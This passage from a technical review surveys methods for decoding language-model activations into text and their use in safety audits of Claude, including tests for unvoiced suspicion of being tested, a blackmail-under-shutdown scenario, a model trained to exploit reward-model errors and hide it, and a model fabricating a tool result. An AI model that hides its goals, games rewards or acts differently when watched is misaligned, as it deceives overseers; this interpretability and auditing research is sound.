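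The score also depends more on some parts of a description than on others. Zhang and Turner cite a finding that the last paragraph matters most, which appears to come from *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a LessWrong post about NLAs for open models. If the opening paragraphs matter little, a false statement in them about the type of text will hardly affect the score.

This pattern may not hold for every kind of text. *NLA thought anchors*, another LessWrong post, studied school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and found that the first sentence mattered most, both for the reconstruction and for whether the description contained the model's final answer. When the model was heading for a wrong answer, importance was spread more evenly across the sentences. An auditor who wants to know which parts of a description the score depends on should therefore remove one part at a time,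 using text similar to the text being audited.

### Training the target model to keep facts readable

If the activation doesn't contain a detail, no change to the decoder will recover it. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target model, with a method called RECAP. During training, it attaches simple linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers. Each head has to predict a chosen fact about the text from the activation. The model then learns to minimise

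total loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the heads

where w sets how much the heads count. The second term pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in its activations in a form that a linear probe can recover. Because the model and its heads could develop a private code of their own, Dingeto judges the result with new probes trained afterwards.

In the story experiments, new probes recovered the chosen facts every time, and the models' ability to predict text barely declined. NLAs trained on these models almost always stated those facts correctly, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The description of Mia's story now put Mia in the forest with a compass, and changing any of these three facts lowered the score by more than 0.3.

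The NLA still made up the parts of the story that came later. In one test, 706 of its 800 claims about the activity and ending were false. RECAP gave the verbalizer more true content to report, but didn't train it to leave out details it had no information about.

Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small model that had already learned from ordinary text. The heads had to predict which of 64 common words had appeared recently. These were the results, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance:

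| | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects whether a chosen word appeared (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the NLA that were correct | 6% | 44% |
| Probe separates the NLA's true claims from false ones (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

More than half of the words the NLA stated were still wrong, although the probe could recover nearly all of the correct words from the same activations. Dingeto tried a larger decoder, other ways of inserting the activation and a direct reward for truth, but none of these made the NLA as accurate as the probe. In practice, RECAP is therefore useful for checking the NLA's claims against a probe. In this experiment, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct.

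A probe can help without RECAP, but it will miss more false claims. In the story experiments with ordinary models, Dingeto flagged a claim only if the probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. All 27 flagged claims were false, but there were 733 false claims about the parts of the story that the activation could have contained. For most claims, the probe wasn't confident enough to give a verdict.

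Dingeto also compared the two checks against an adversary who replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173 on average, but the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022. The adversary therefore removed about 87% of the score's already limited ability to detect a false word. The probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from these false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, because editing the description doesn't change the activation. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

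The protection covers only the facts that the developers chose. For the next 64 most frequent words, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary model (0.66 against 0.70). Covering more facts also makes the model worse at predicting text. With 64 words, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words the average token became about 13% to 18% less probable. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and Dingeto didn't test a larger model.

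Developers would also have to keep the heads in place during further training. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without them, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers would have to update their probes too. In the story experiments, the accuracy of probes fitted to a model dropped almost to chance after 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, and a simple linear correction restored the probes' accuracy.

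Even a correct probe reading shows only that the activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP also needs a correct label for every training example. It is easy to label whether a word appeared in a text, but nobody can label whether a model believes it is being tested, so developers can't apply the method directly to the claims that matter most in an audit.

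## Retraining decoders to make fewer false claims

RECAP requires retraining the target model. Auditors usually can't do that, but they may be able to retrain the decoder. For NLAs, the reconstruction reward is an obvious thing to change, because it favours claims that help reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true. But studies disagree about whether training on this reward makes NLAs less accurate.

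### Flat in Claude, rising in small open models

Three studies tracked false claims from the warm start to the end of reconstruction training:

| Study | Target models | Judge | Counted as false | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Checkable claims that the judge finds false | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Up by as much as 11 points |
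| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Graded from 0 to 1, skipping claims that can't be settled | Accurate share down from 21% to 7.6% |

The definitions alone could produce different trends. Suppose an NLA describes a list of songs as coming from a blog in Washington, and the list doesn't mention a city. Lek and colleagues would count the claim as unsupported, but a judge that skips undecidable claims would leave it out. Now suppose the text supports 30 of 100 claims at the start of training, contradicts 30 and leaves 40 undecided. By the end, it supports 20, contradicts 20 and leaves 60 undecided. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims has risen from 70% to 80%, but half of the decidable claims are false both times.

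This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Turner's judge also skipped undecidable claims, and they still found a steep decline. Their study and that of Lek and colleagues both used Qwen2.5-7B as the target model, but they used different judges and different models to write the warm-start descriptions. The rise on that model is therefore fairly well supported.

An unreliable judge would make any trend look smaller. If Haiku 4.5 gave the wrong verdict on 15% of claims at random, a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 7. That reduction is too small to make a steep rise look flat, so the Claude NLAs probably behaved differently. They are built on much larger models, and their descriptions can run to about 500 tokens, compared with 150 in the two studies of open models. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

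Lek and colleagues also report that false claims rise with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the index they correlate with FVE measures writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, and because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be strongly correlated.

A fourth study may show the opposite. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing report that every evaluation of their Qwen3-8B NLAs improved in the first 100 steps of reconstruction training. These evaluations include the accuracy of claims about the text, so accuracy apparently rose at first. The effect of reconstruction training on accuracy seems to vary, perhaps with the model, the warm start and the length of training.

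The descriptions can become more informative even as false claims increase. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. A judge that read only the NLA's description had to choose between two answers to a question like "Who lent the book?" Reconstruction training raised the typical probability of the correct answer from about 60–67% to about 68–82%, depending on the model. A new reward should therefore reduce false claims without making the descriptions less informative.

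### Learning a distribution instead of a single activation

Lek and colleagues argue that the ordinary reward doesn't measure part of what a description conveys. The reconstructor's best answer is based on the average of the activations that fit a description, so narrowing down the possibilities doesn't increase the reward unless it changes that average.

To see the problem in a simple case, suppose an activation is a single number measuring how favourable a film review is. Half of all reviews are moderate and score −1 or 1 with equal probability. The other half are neutral or extreme, and score 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The verbalizer can write "a moderate review" or "a neutral or extreme review".

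| Description | Possible activations | Mean | Smallest average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderate" | −1, 1 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| "Neutral or extreme" | −2, 0, 2 | 0 | ⅛ × 4 + ¾ × 0 + ⅛ × 4 = 1 |
| None | All five | 0 | 1 |

The reconstructor's best prediction is 0 every time, so the FVE is 0 even if the verbalizer always picks the right description. When a review scores 1, the true description "moderate" and the false description "neutral or extreme" both get a reward of −1.

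Without a description, a score of 1 has a probability of 1/4. The true description raises this to 1/2, a gain of log 2 in log-probability, and the false description lowers it to zero. A reward based on the probability of the actual activation would therefore favour the true description.

The two variances have to match for this example to work in one dimension. In an NLA, activations and reconstructions all have length 1, so the mean alone determines the best score. For a reconstruction u,

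‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u

and the smallest average error for a description z is 2 − 2‖E[h | z]‖. Two descriptions whose average activations have the same length therefore have the same best average error, however different the activations behind them are.

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, trains the reconstructor to learn the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. It uses denoising, the technique behind many image generators:

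1. The method rescales the activation to get x and mixes it with random noise ε, giving x′ = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.
2. The reconstructor receives x′, the noise level and the description, and estimates the noise.
3. The method repeats this at noise levels from almost pure noise to almost pure signal. The verbalizer's reward is higher the smaller the total error.

With λ = log(a²/b²) as the measure of the noise level, the reward is

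R = −½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ] dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the description, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given that description.

The film reviews show why adding noise helps. Suppose the true score is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the noisy reading is 1.1. Given "a moderate review", the possible scores are −1 and 1, and the reconstructor's best estimate is about 1.00. Given "a neutral or extreme review", the plausible scores are 0 and 2, and its best estimate is 0.45. The true description now gives a much smaller error, although the reviews covered by each description have the same mean score.

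The reconstructor needs to learn the variance of the activations as well as their mean. An earlier version compared the real activation with samples from the reconstructor. Outside the 64 directions in which activations vary most, the variance of those samples fell from 96% of the real variance to 78%. With the denoising reward, the variance settled at the correct level.

A verbalizer can still earn a high reward while making false claims. One that always wrote "baking" for texts about dogs would score perfectly under Flow-NLA too, because the reconstructor could learn which activations "baking" stands for. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour unsupported wording, and treat its effect on false claims as something to test by experiment.

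### Results for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus

They trained an ordinary NLA and a Flow-NLA for each of the three open models. A judge then used the descriptions to answer questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. The judge also predicted whether the target model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification. The behaviour score is the F1 score for these predictions, where 100 is perfect.

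| Target and method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Property questions right | Behaviour score | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 83.7% | 79.7% | 74.9 | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 72.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 77.8% | 84.2% | 82.4 | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus, ordinary | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.6 | 1.50 |
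| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 69.6 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims on all three models, and its descriptions were about as useful for answering questions. The improvement was largest for Gemma, where the share of supported claims rose from 22% to 39%. Most claims from every Flow-NLA were still unsupported or contradicted.

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did no better than the ordinary ones. Between 76% and 93% of their claims failed the same test. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, 93%, compared with 84% for the rerun. Differences in training may explain part of this gap. Anthropic drew half of the activations for its reconstruction training from chats, while Lek and colleagues trained and mostly tested on other kinds of text.

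During training, Flow-NLA's rate of false claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. The new reward therefore seems mainly to prevent the damage that ordinary training does to small models. A Flow-NLA that starts from poor descriptions might stay inaccurate, but nobody has tested this by repeating Zhang and Turner's experiment with false descriptions.

We also can't be sure that learning the distribution caused the improvement. Flow-NLA scores descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, whereas the standard recipe uses only the latest weights. This steadier scoring might itself reduce errors. Training an ordinary NLA with the averaged reconstructor would test this. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between their runs also limit what they can attribute to the reward.

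Small changes to the reward can greatly affect how well a decoder writes. Anthropic's recipe computes the reward from the logarithm of the reconstruction error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues informally tried removing the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE. Some of Flow-NLA's advantage in writing quality could have a similarly simple cause.

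### Checking names against the source text

A LessWrong post from July 2026 proposed rewarding accuracy more directly by adding a score g to the reward. This score is the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in a description that also appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the source text, g is 0.5. A text search can calculate g without a judge model.

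The post's author first trained an ordinary NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. Reconstruction training raised its FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a judge model found that the source text didn't support about 90% of its specific claims. Training then continued with the new term in the reward:

| Further steps | Specifics found in the text (g) | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.413 |
| 400 | 26.8% | 0.417 |
| 800 | 41.7% | 0.419 |

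The share of matching specifics more than tripled, and reconstruction did not get worse. Ten judge models also chose the new descriptions 83.6% of the time. When the same judges compared descriptions from before and after ordinary reconstruction training, they chose the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

The author argues that accuracy and reconstruction can improve together because the reconstructor already relies on specifics, including false ones. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting its topics and style. In one description, changing Bing Maps to a payment service and Redmond to Austin lowered FVE by 0.89. Dingeto found tiny effects when changing one specific claim at a time, which is compatible with these results because many small effects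 can add up.

The rise in g is weaker evidence of improvement than the judges' preference, because the new reward optimises g. A verbalizer can raise g by leaving out specifics. Dropping the 17 in the example above increases g from 0.5 to 1, and the post doesn't report how many specifics the descriptions contained before and after retraining. A claim can also be false even if its words match the text. If the text describes a 71-year-old Jake who lives at number 17, the description "Jake, 17" scores 1 despite giving the wrong age.

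The experiment covered one model. It also had no comparison run with 800 more steps of ordinary training, so the small rise in FVE could come from the extra training alone.

### Fifty steps with a judge

A judge model can assess whole claims. Bazzani and Mossing added one to the training of their Qwen3-8B NLAs. These NLAs receive activations from 28 layers at one token and a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens, but they have to reconstruct only layer 24. After 500 steps of ordinary training, the researchers trained three of the NLAs for 50 more steps with an extra reward.

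For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens, and the NLA's eight candidate descriptions in random order. It checked claims about the text against the source and claims about what would come next against the continuations. It then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9, which changed the reward to

reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

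A score of 9 from the judge adds 0.0213 to the reward, and a score of 1 subtracts the same amount. The researchers chose this size so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in rewards, and they phased in the adjustment over the first 25 steps.

The instructions favour claims that are both specific and correct. They penalise false names and misquotations heavily, and give almost no credit for vague remarks that are technically true. This should make the reward harder to exploit than one based on a search for matching words.

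Bazzani and Mossing report that the 50 steps substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, but they give the size of the gain only in a chart. They measured the share of correct claims among those that Opus 4.8 could grade, on 1,000 web documents and chatbot conversations. Opus 4.8 was also the judge during training, so the NLAs may partly have learned to make claims that this model accepts. Grading the same descriptions with an unrelated judge would show how much of the gain remains.

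Retraining meaningfully worsened results on only one evaluation, which tests sensitivity to injected concepts. The researchers add a vector for a concept to the activations at layer 12 while the model reads an unrelated document, then check whether the NLA's description mentions the concept. The retrained NLAs mentioned it less often.

### Why longer supervision produced vague text

The researchers had first tried penalising false claims throughout training. This reduced them, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. One source text announces an event of a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards as prizes, and ends with the program's wish to "raise awareness of" something. The two NLAs described it as follows:

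| | Ordinary NLA | Penalised throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A UC Berkeley student organisation and a club at Loyola Chicago | "likely university setting" |
| Event | Lunches to encourage students from China to take Korean classes | An academic event or presentation involving Korean language or culture |
| Supposed wording of the ending | "promote the awareness of" | "highlight the awareness of" |

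The ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, apparently because the activation conveyed only that the setting was an American campus. The penalised NLA avoided both mistakes but gave less information about the text. It still misquoted the ending, so hedging didn't prevent every invention.

A simple calculation shows why a penalty can lead to hedging. Suppose that a correct specific claim earns 1 point, a false one costs c points, and a vague but true claim earns v points. If the verbalizer has a probability p of getting the specific claim right, the specific claim is worth more on average only if

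p − c(1 − p) > v, or equivalently p > (v + c)/(1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1 for a false claim and a reward of v = 0.1 for a vague one, the verbalizer should make a specific claim only when it has more than a 55% chance of being true. In Anthropic's Opus 4.6 study, only 28% of the claims about entities were true, so at that accuracy the vague claim is the better choice. Without a penalty (c = 0), the threshold falls to 10%, and guessing a university earns more reward on average.

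Some hedging is desirable. If an activation doesn't identify the university, "likely university setting" is a better report than "UC Berkeley". But retraining can also make the verbalizer vague about details it could have recovered, because hedging everywhere is easier to learn than judging each case. To distinguish useful hedging from this excess vagueness, researchers would have to measure how many recoverable details disappear along with the false ones, for instance by using a probe to identify which details the activation contains.

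Using the judge for only 50 steps mostly avoided the problem. The vagueness score, which Opus 4.8 also assigned, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

### Evaluations closer to an audit

An NLA could become more accurate about the text and less useful to an auditor. To measure usefulness more directly, Bazzani and Mossing built three kinds of tests with known answers:

- **Latent knowledge.** The judge uses an NLA's descriptions to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author.
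- **Influence of a hint.** Qwen answers 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct option, then one with the mark next to a wrong option. If it answers the last question wrongly, the judge has to decide from an NLA description whether the mark caused the mistake. The researchers know the answer because they also ran the question without the mark.
- **Fabrication.** Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and instead makes one up and doesn't admit it. The judge checks whether descriptions of the invented passage indicate that Qwen knew the information was false.

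On the latent-knowledge tests, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. This suggests that its activations contained information that it couldn't or wouldn't report. But the much stronger Opus 4.8 inferred the answers well from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model would learn less from the NLA.

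After the gains of the first 100 training steps, the results varied by task. The descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying the method behind a maths answer. They remained about as useful for detecting the hint's influence and a blogger's age, and became more useful for recovering secret words in Taboo and injected concepts for most of the 500 steps.

The researchers suggest a different reason for each pattern. The activations may contain little about a blogger's age or about what Qwen would have answered without the hint. They may contain information about a book's period, but mentioning it may do little to improve the reconstruction, so more useful words gradually replace it. Mentioning secret words and injected concepts may increase the reward, but the NLA may need more training to learn to do so. If these explanations are right, a new reward would help with the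 books and maths problems, and longer training would help with Taboo, but neither would help much with the hints.

In these tests, the best amount of transcript for an NLA to cover at once depended on the task. Averaging the activations over many tokens saves computation, but on Taboo it made the secret word harder to recover, because the word shows up mainly at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Averaging helped detect fabrication, but only until the window extended beyond the invented passage.

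### Claims that the judge can't check

The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the decoder receives no direct penalty for falsely claiming that Qwen suspects a test. AVPO's rewards have the same gap because each part compares the reconstruction with the source text.

Such a reward could still train the decoder to drop claims about the model's reasoning. Suppose one description reads "The user wants to reset a password; the model suspects a test" and another reads "The user wants to reset a password; the message mentions a work laptop". Even if both are entirely true, the second should score higher, because the judge can confirm both of its claims. With only 150 tokens available, training would favour including the laptop over the model's suspicion. The instructions also conflict on this point, because they reserve the lowest score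 for descriptions that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable. A description consisting mainly of claims about the model's beliefs could therefore still lose reward.

The sampled continuations help a judge check claims about internal states that the model later expresses. When Opus 4.6 planned to end its couplet with "rabbit", the word wasn't in the text so far but appeared in what the model wrote next. A judge that reads continuations could credit a claim that the model expects "rabbit", but not a claim that the model has a suspicion it never expresses.

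The loss of sensitivity to injected concepts may be an early sign of this problem. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the document, so a correct report of it looks invented to anyone who checks it against the text. The NLAs never saw injected concepts in training, but they may have learned not to mention subjects that the surrounding text gives no reason to expect. Their greater vagueness could also explain the loss. Either way, the change made the NLAs worse at reporting something found only in the activation.

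More hopefully, a verbalizer that learns to omit a university it can't read from the activation might also learn to omit a motive it can't read. The fabrication test comes closest to measuring this, because it is about whether Qwen knew it was making something up. But its results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare NLAs, so it provides no evidence either way.

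Developers could train for such claims by creating internal states with known contents. They could inject concepts into some activations and reward the verbalizer for naming them, while penalising the same words when nothing had been injected. Bauer and colleagues followed a related principle by training their oracles on questions that should be answerable from the activations. But a verbalizer trained on injected concepts might learn to recognise only the unusually strong or constant signals that injection produces. A fair test would therefore need states that arise without injection, such as the planned rhyme, which researchers can confirm from the model's later behaviour.

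## Using unreliable decodings in safety audits of Claude

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's auditors used NLA descriptions to form hypotheses about why the model had behaved oddly, although they knew the descriptions were partly false. They then tested each hypothesis by another method, and the strength of the evidence in each case depends mostly on that method.

### A rigged calculator

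In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. It had been instructed to report results accurately, but it had also been told that, for security reasons, users couldn't see tool outputs.

The transcript doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 preferred its own answer, misread the tool's output or decided to mislead the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions supported the first explanation. The model had apparently worked out 491 while reading the problem and gone back to that number when it wrote its reply. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that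 it had planned to deceive anyone.

They then made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. Another, for numbers ending in 92, was active while it read the tool's output. Both features contributed to the answer, but the first contributed more. The model therefore probably read the tool's output correctly but gave it less weight.

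The graph supports the descriptions' account of where 491 came from. But Šekrst and Geld point out that such a graph is only a hypothesis until someone changes the features and gets the predicted answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. Researchers could suppress the feature for 91 and check whether Opus 4.6 reports 492. They could also give the model a problem too hard to solve without the tool. If the account is right, it should report whatever the tool returns.

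Neither the descriptions nor the graph established why Opus 4.6 didn't mention 492. The reference to deception may be a correct reading of the model's state. But if the activation contained both numbers and which one the model was about to report, the verbalizer could have inferred deception from those alone. The descriptions at earlier tokens didn't refer to deception, but this is only weak evidence that the model hadn't planned to deceive, because descriptions often omit some of what an activation contains.

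### Replies in Russian

The auditors made more progress on the English messages that early versions of Opus 4.6 answered in other languages. In one, the user mentions vodka and the model replies in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions of five such transcripts for language names. The replies were in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Comparing the transcripts is a good control for stock answers, because a verbalizer that tended to write "Russian" about any text would have done so in the Korean and Arabic transcripts too.

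The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in its fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would have taught the model to guess that language from faint cues. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

The discovery confirms that the faulty data existed. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the behaviour. The search relied only on the descriptions being right about the language, so any invented quotations in them did not affect it.

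### Measuring whether Opus 4.6 suspects a test

Recent Claude models sometimes say they suspect they are in a safety test. If a model can also suspect this without saying so, its good behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and will shut it down. In the decoded transcript, the model didn't blackmail him or mention a test, but one of the decoder's descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

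To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and decoded their activations. A grader model checked each description for signs of test awareness, and one positive description was enough to flag the whole transcript. Distinguishing references to a test from remarks about a task's format proved difficult. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

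Each transcript has 50 descriptions, and flagging any one of them flags the transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary transcripts. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Under the same assumption, that corresponds to flagging about 0.08% of descriptions, so the disagreements in the hand-graded sample probably came from harder cases.

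The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise level. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic reports 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. On ordinary claude.ai conversations, the rate was below 1%. The 4% comes from 2 flags in 50, which a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14% could plausibly produce. The difference between 4% and 5% therefore means little, but 26% is much harder to explain as noise.

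The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model openly stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the suspicion shows up in only 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response. A random sample of 50 tokens would then include at least one of those tokens only about 40% of the time.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure followed. They did this in three ways:

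- They compared tests with ordinary use, as in the figures above.
- They steered the model with a vector, calculated as the difference between its activations on a prompt that says it is undergoing testing and on a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

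These results support using the measure to compare one test with another. But the researchers point out that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and that the rule of flagging a transcript based on any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

### Suspicion or recognition of a format

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they object that the study doesn't show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt seems, or whether its layout resembles a benchmark's, would respond to the three manipulations in the same way.

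This objection applies to some of the flagged descriptions. The grader counted references to a "GPQA-style question" and to the conventions of MMLU questions as awareness. (GPQA and MMLU are sets of exam-like questions for testing models.) A model can recognise this style without concluding that anyone is testing it. The verbalizer may even have added the benchmark's name to an activation that represented only a hard chemistry question. The two flagged coding transcripts may have the same problem, because both were conversations about designing evaluations.

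The steering results are the best reply because the prompts and their layout stayed the same, so a measure of layout alone shouldn't have changed. Adding the vector proves little, since a decoder can report a concept that researchers have just injected, as the activation oracle did with pirates. Subtracting it is more informative because it weakens something that was already there. On three evaluations from the Opus 4.6 audit, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the references in the descriptions and the model's own statements that it suspected a test. The descriptions and statements therefore seem to depend on related states, at least in those evaluations. This doesn't establish what the state was in transcripts where the model didn't say it suspected a test.

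A cleaner test would use benchmark questions that come up in ordinary life, such as a student asking for help with a past exam paper. The measure should stay low on these conversations if it tracks suspicion, but be about as high as on the benchmark itself if it tracks format.

An auditor might not need to settle whether the state is a belief. If suppressing it makes the model misbehave more often in a safety test, and equally strong changes in random directions do not, then the model's good behaviour depended partly on that state and the test result is less reassuring.

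Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would require far fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question could prompt the model to draw a conclusion it hadn't reached before, and because a deceptive model could lie. They expect the verbalizer to add fewer inferences because it receives only one activation. But it can still add some, and it could easily infer from the subject and style that the transcript came from a benchmark.

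### A fictitious Oxford study

An audit game tests whether an investigator can find a secret that researchers have planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This version's training data included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

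The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find an instance of one, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

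In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, decoded activations from the reply and found references to known reward-model biases. When the researchers decoded nine prompts themselves, some descriptions named the Oxford study, even for a prompt as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks agents found.

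Decodings usually get specific details like the study's name wrong, but this one was right. Its source is less clear. The NLA's training text never mentioned the study, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had the same knowledge in its weights. The activation may have represented the study, or it may have represented only that the model was adding chocolate, with the verbalizer supplying the rest, as other decoders supplied countries for people's names.

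One result suggests that the mention of reward models came from the activation rather than from the verbalizer's memory of the study. The NLA that mentioned them was trained on a layer just before the midpoint of the network. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual quirks but didn't mention reward models. If recovering a quirk were enough to make the verbalizer recall the study, these NLAs should have mentioned reward models too. But the NLAs were trained separately, and training may have changed what each tends to write.

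Swapping the models would be a better test. Researchers could take activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which never learned about the study, and give them to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name would have to come from its own weights. They could also train a verbalizer from the original model and give it the misaligned model's activations. If that verbalizer referred to reward-model biases, the activations would almost certainly contain them. The second test seems feasible because the researchers report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model.

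The source hardly matters within the game, because the agent had to find out what the model knew, and the verbalizer's knowledge of the study came from that model. It would matter to an auditor who wanted to report that the model was thinking about the study while writing the recipe. An auditor who looked up the name might also have dismissed it as another invention, since the study doesn't exist.

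### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders help explain behaviour that nobody planted. They ran models on prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. An agent looked for surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find what had caused them.

For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that takes two numbers called "max" and "min", in that order, and returns a random number. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The misleading names evidently caused the error.

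The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to a tool that reads activations.

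None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC changed by −0.012 with an NLA and by −0.005 with either an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, all within noise. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

Opus 4.8 changed its answers in response to the tools, but they misled it or left out the relevant information often enough to offset the cases where they helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect in the NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the true claims.

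Karvonen and colleagues suggest that decoders do better in audit games because a secret word or a fictitious study appears nowhere in the prompt, so any mention of it in a decoding stands out. The names "max" and "min" do appear in the prompt, and the hard part is judging whether they matter.

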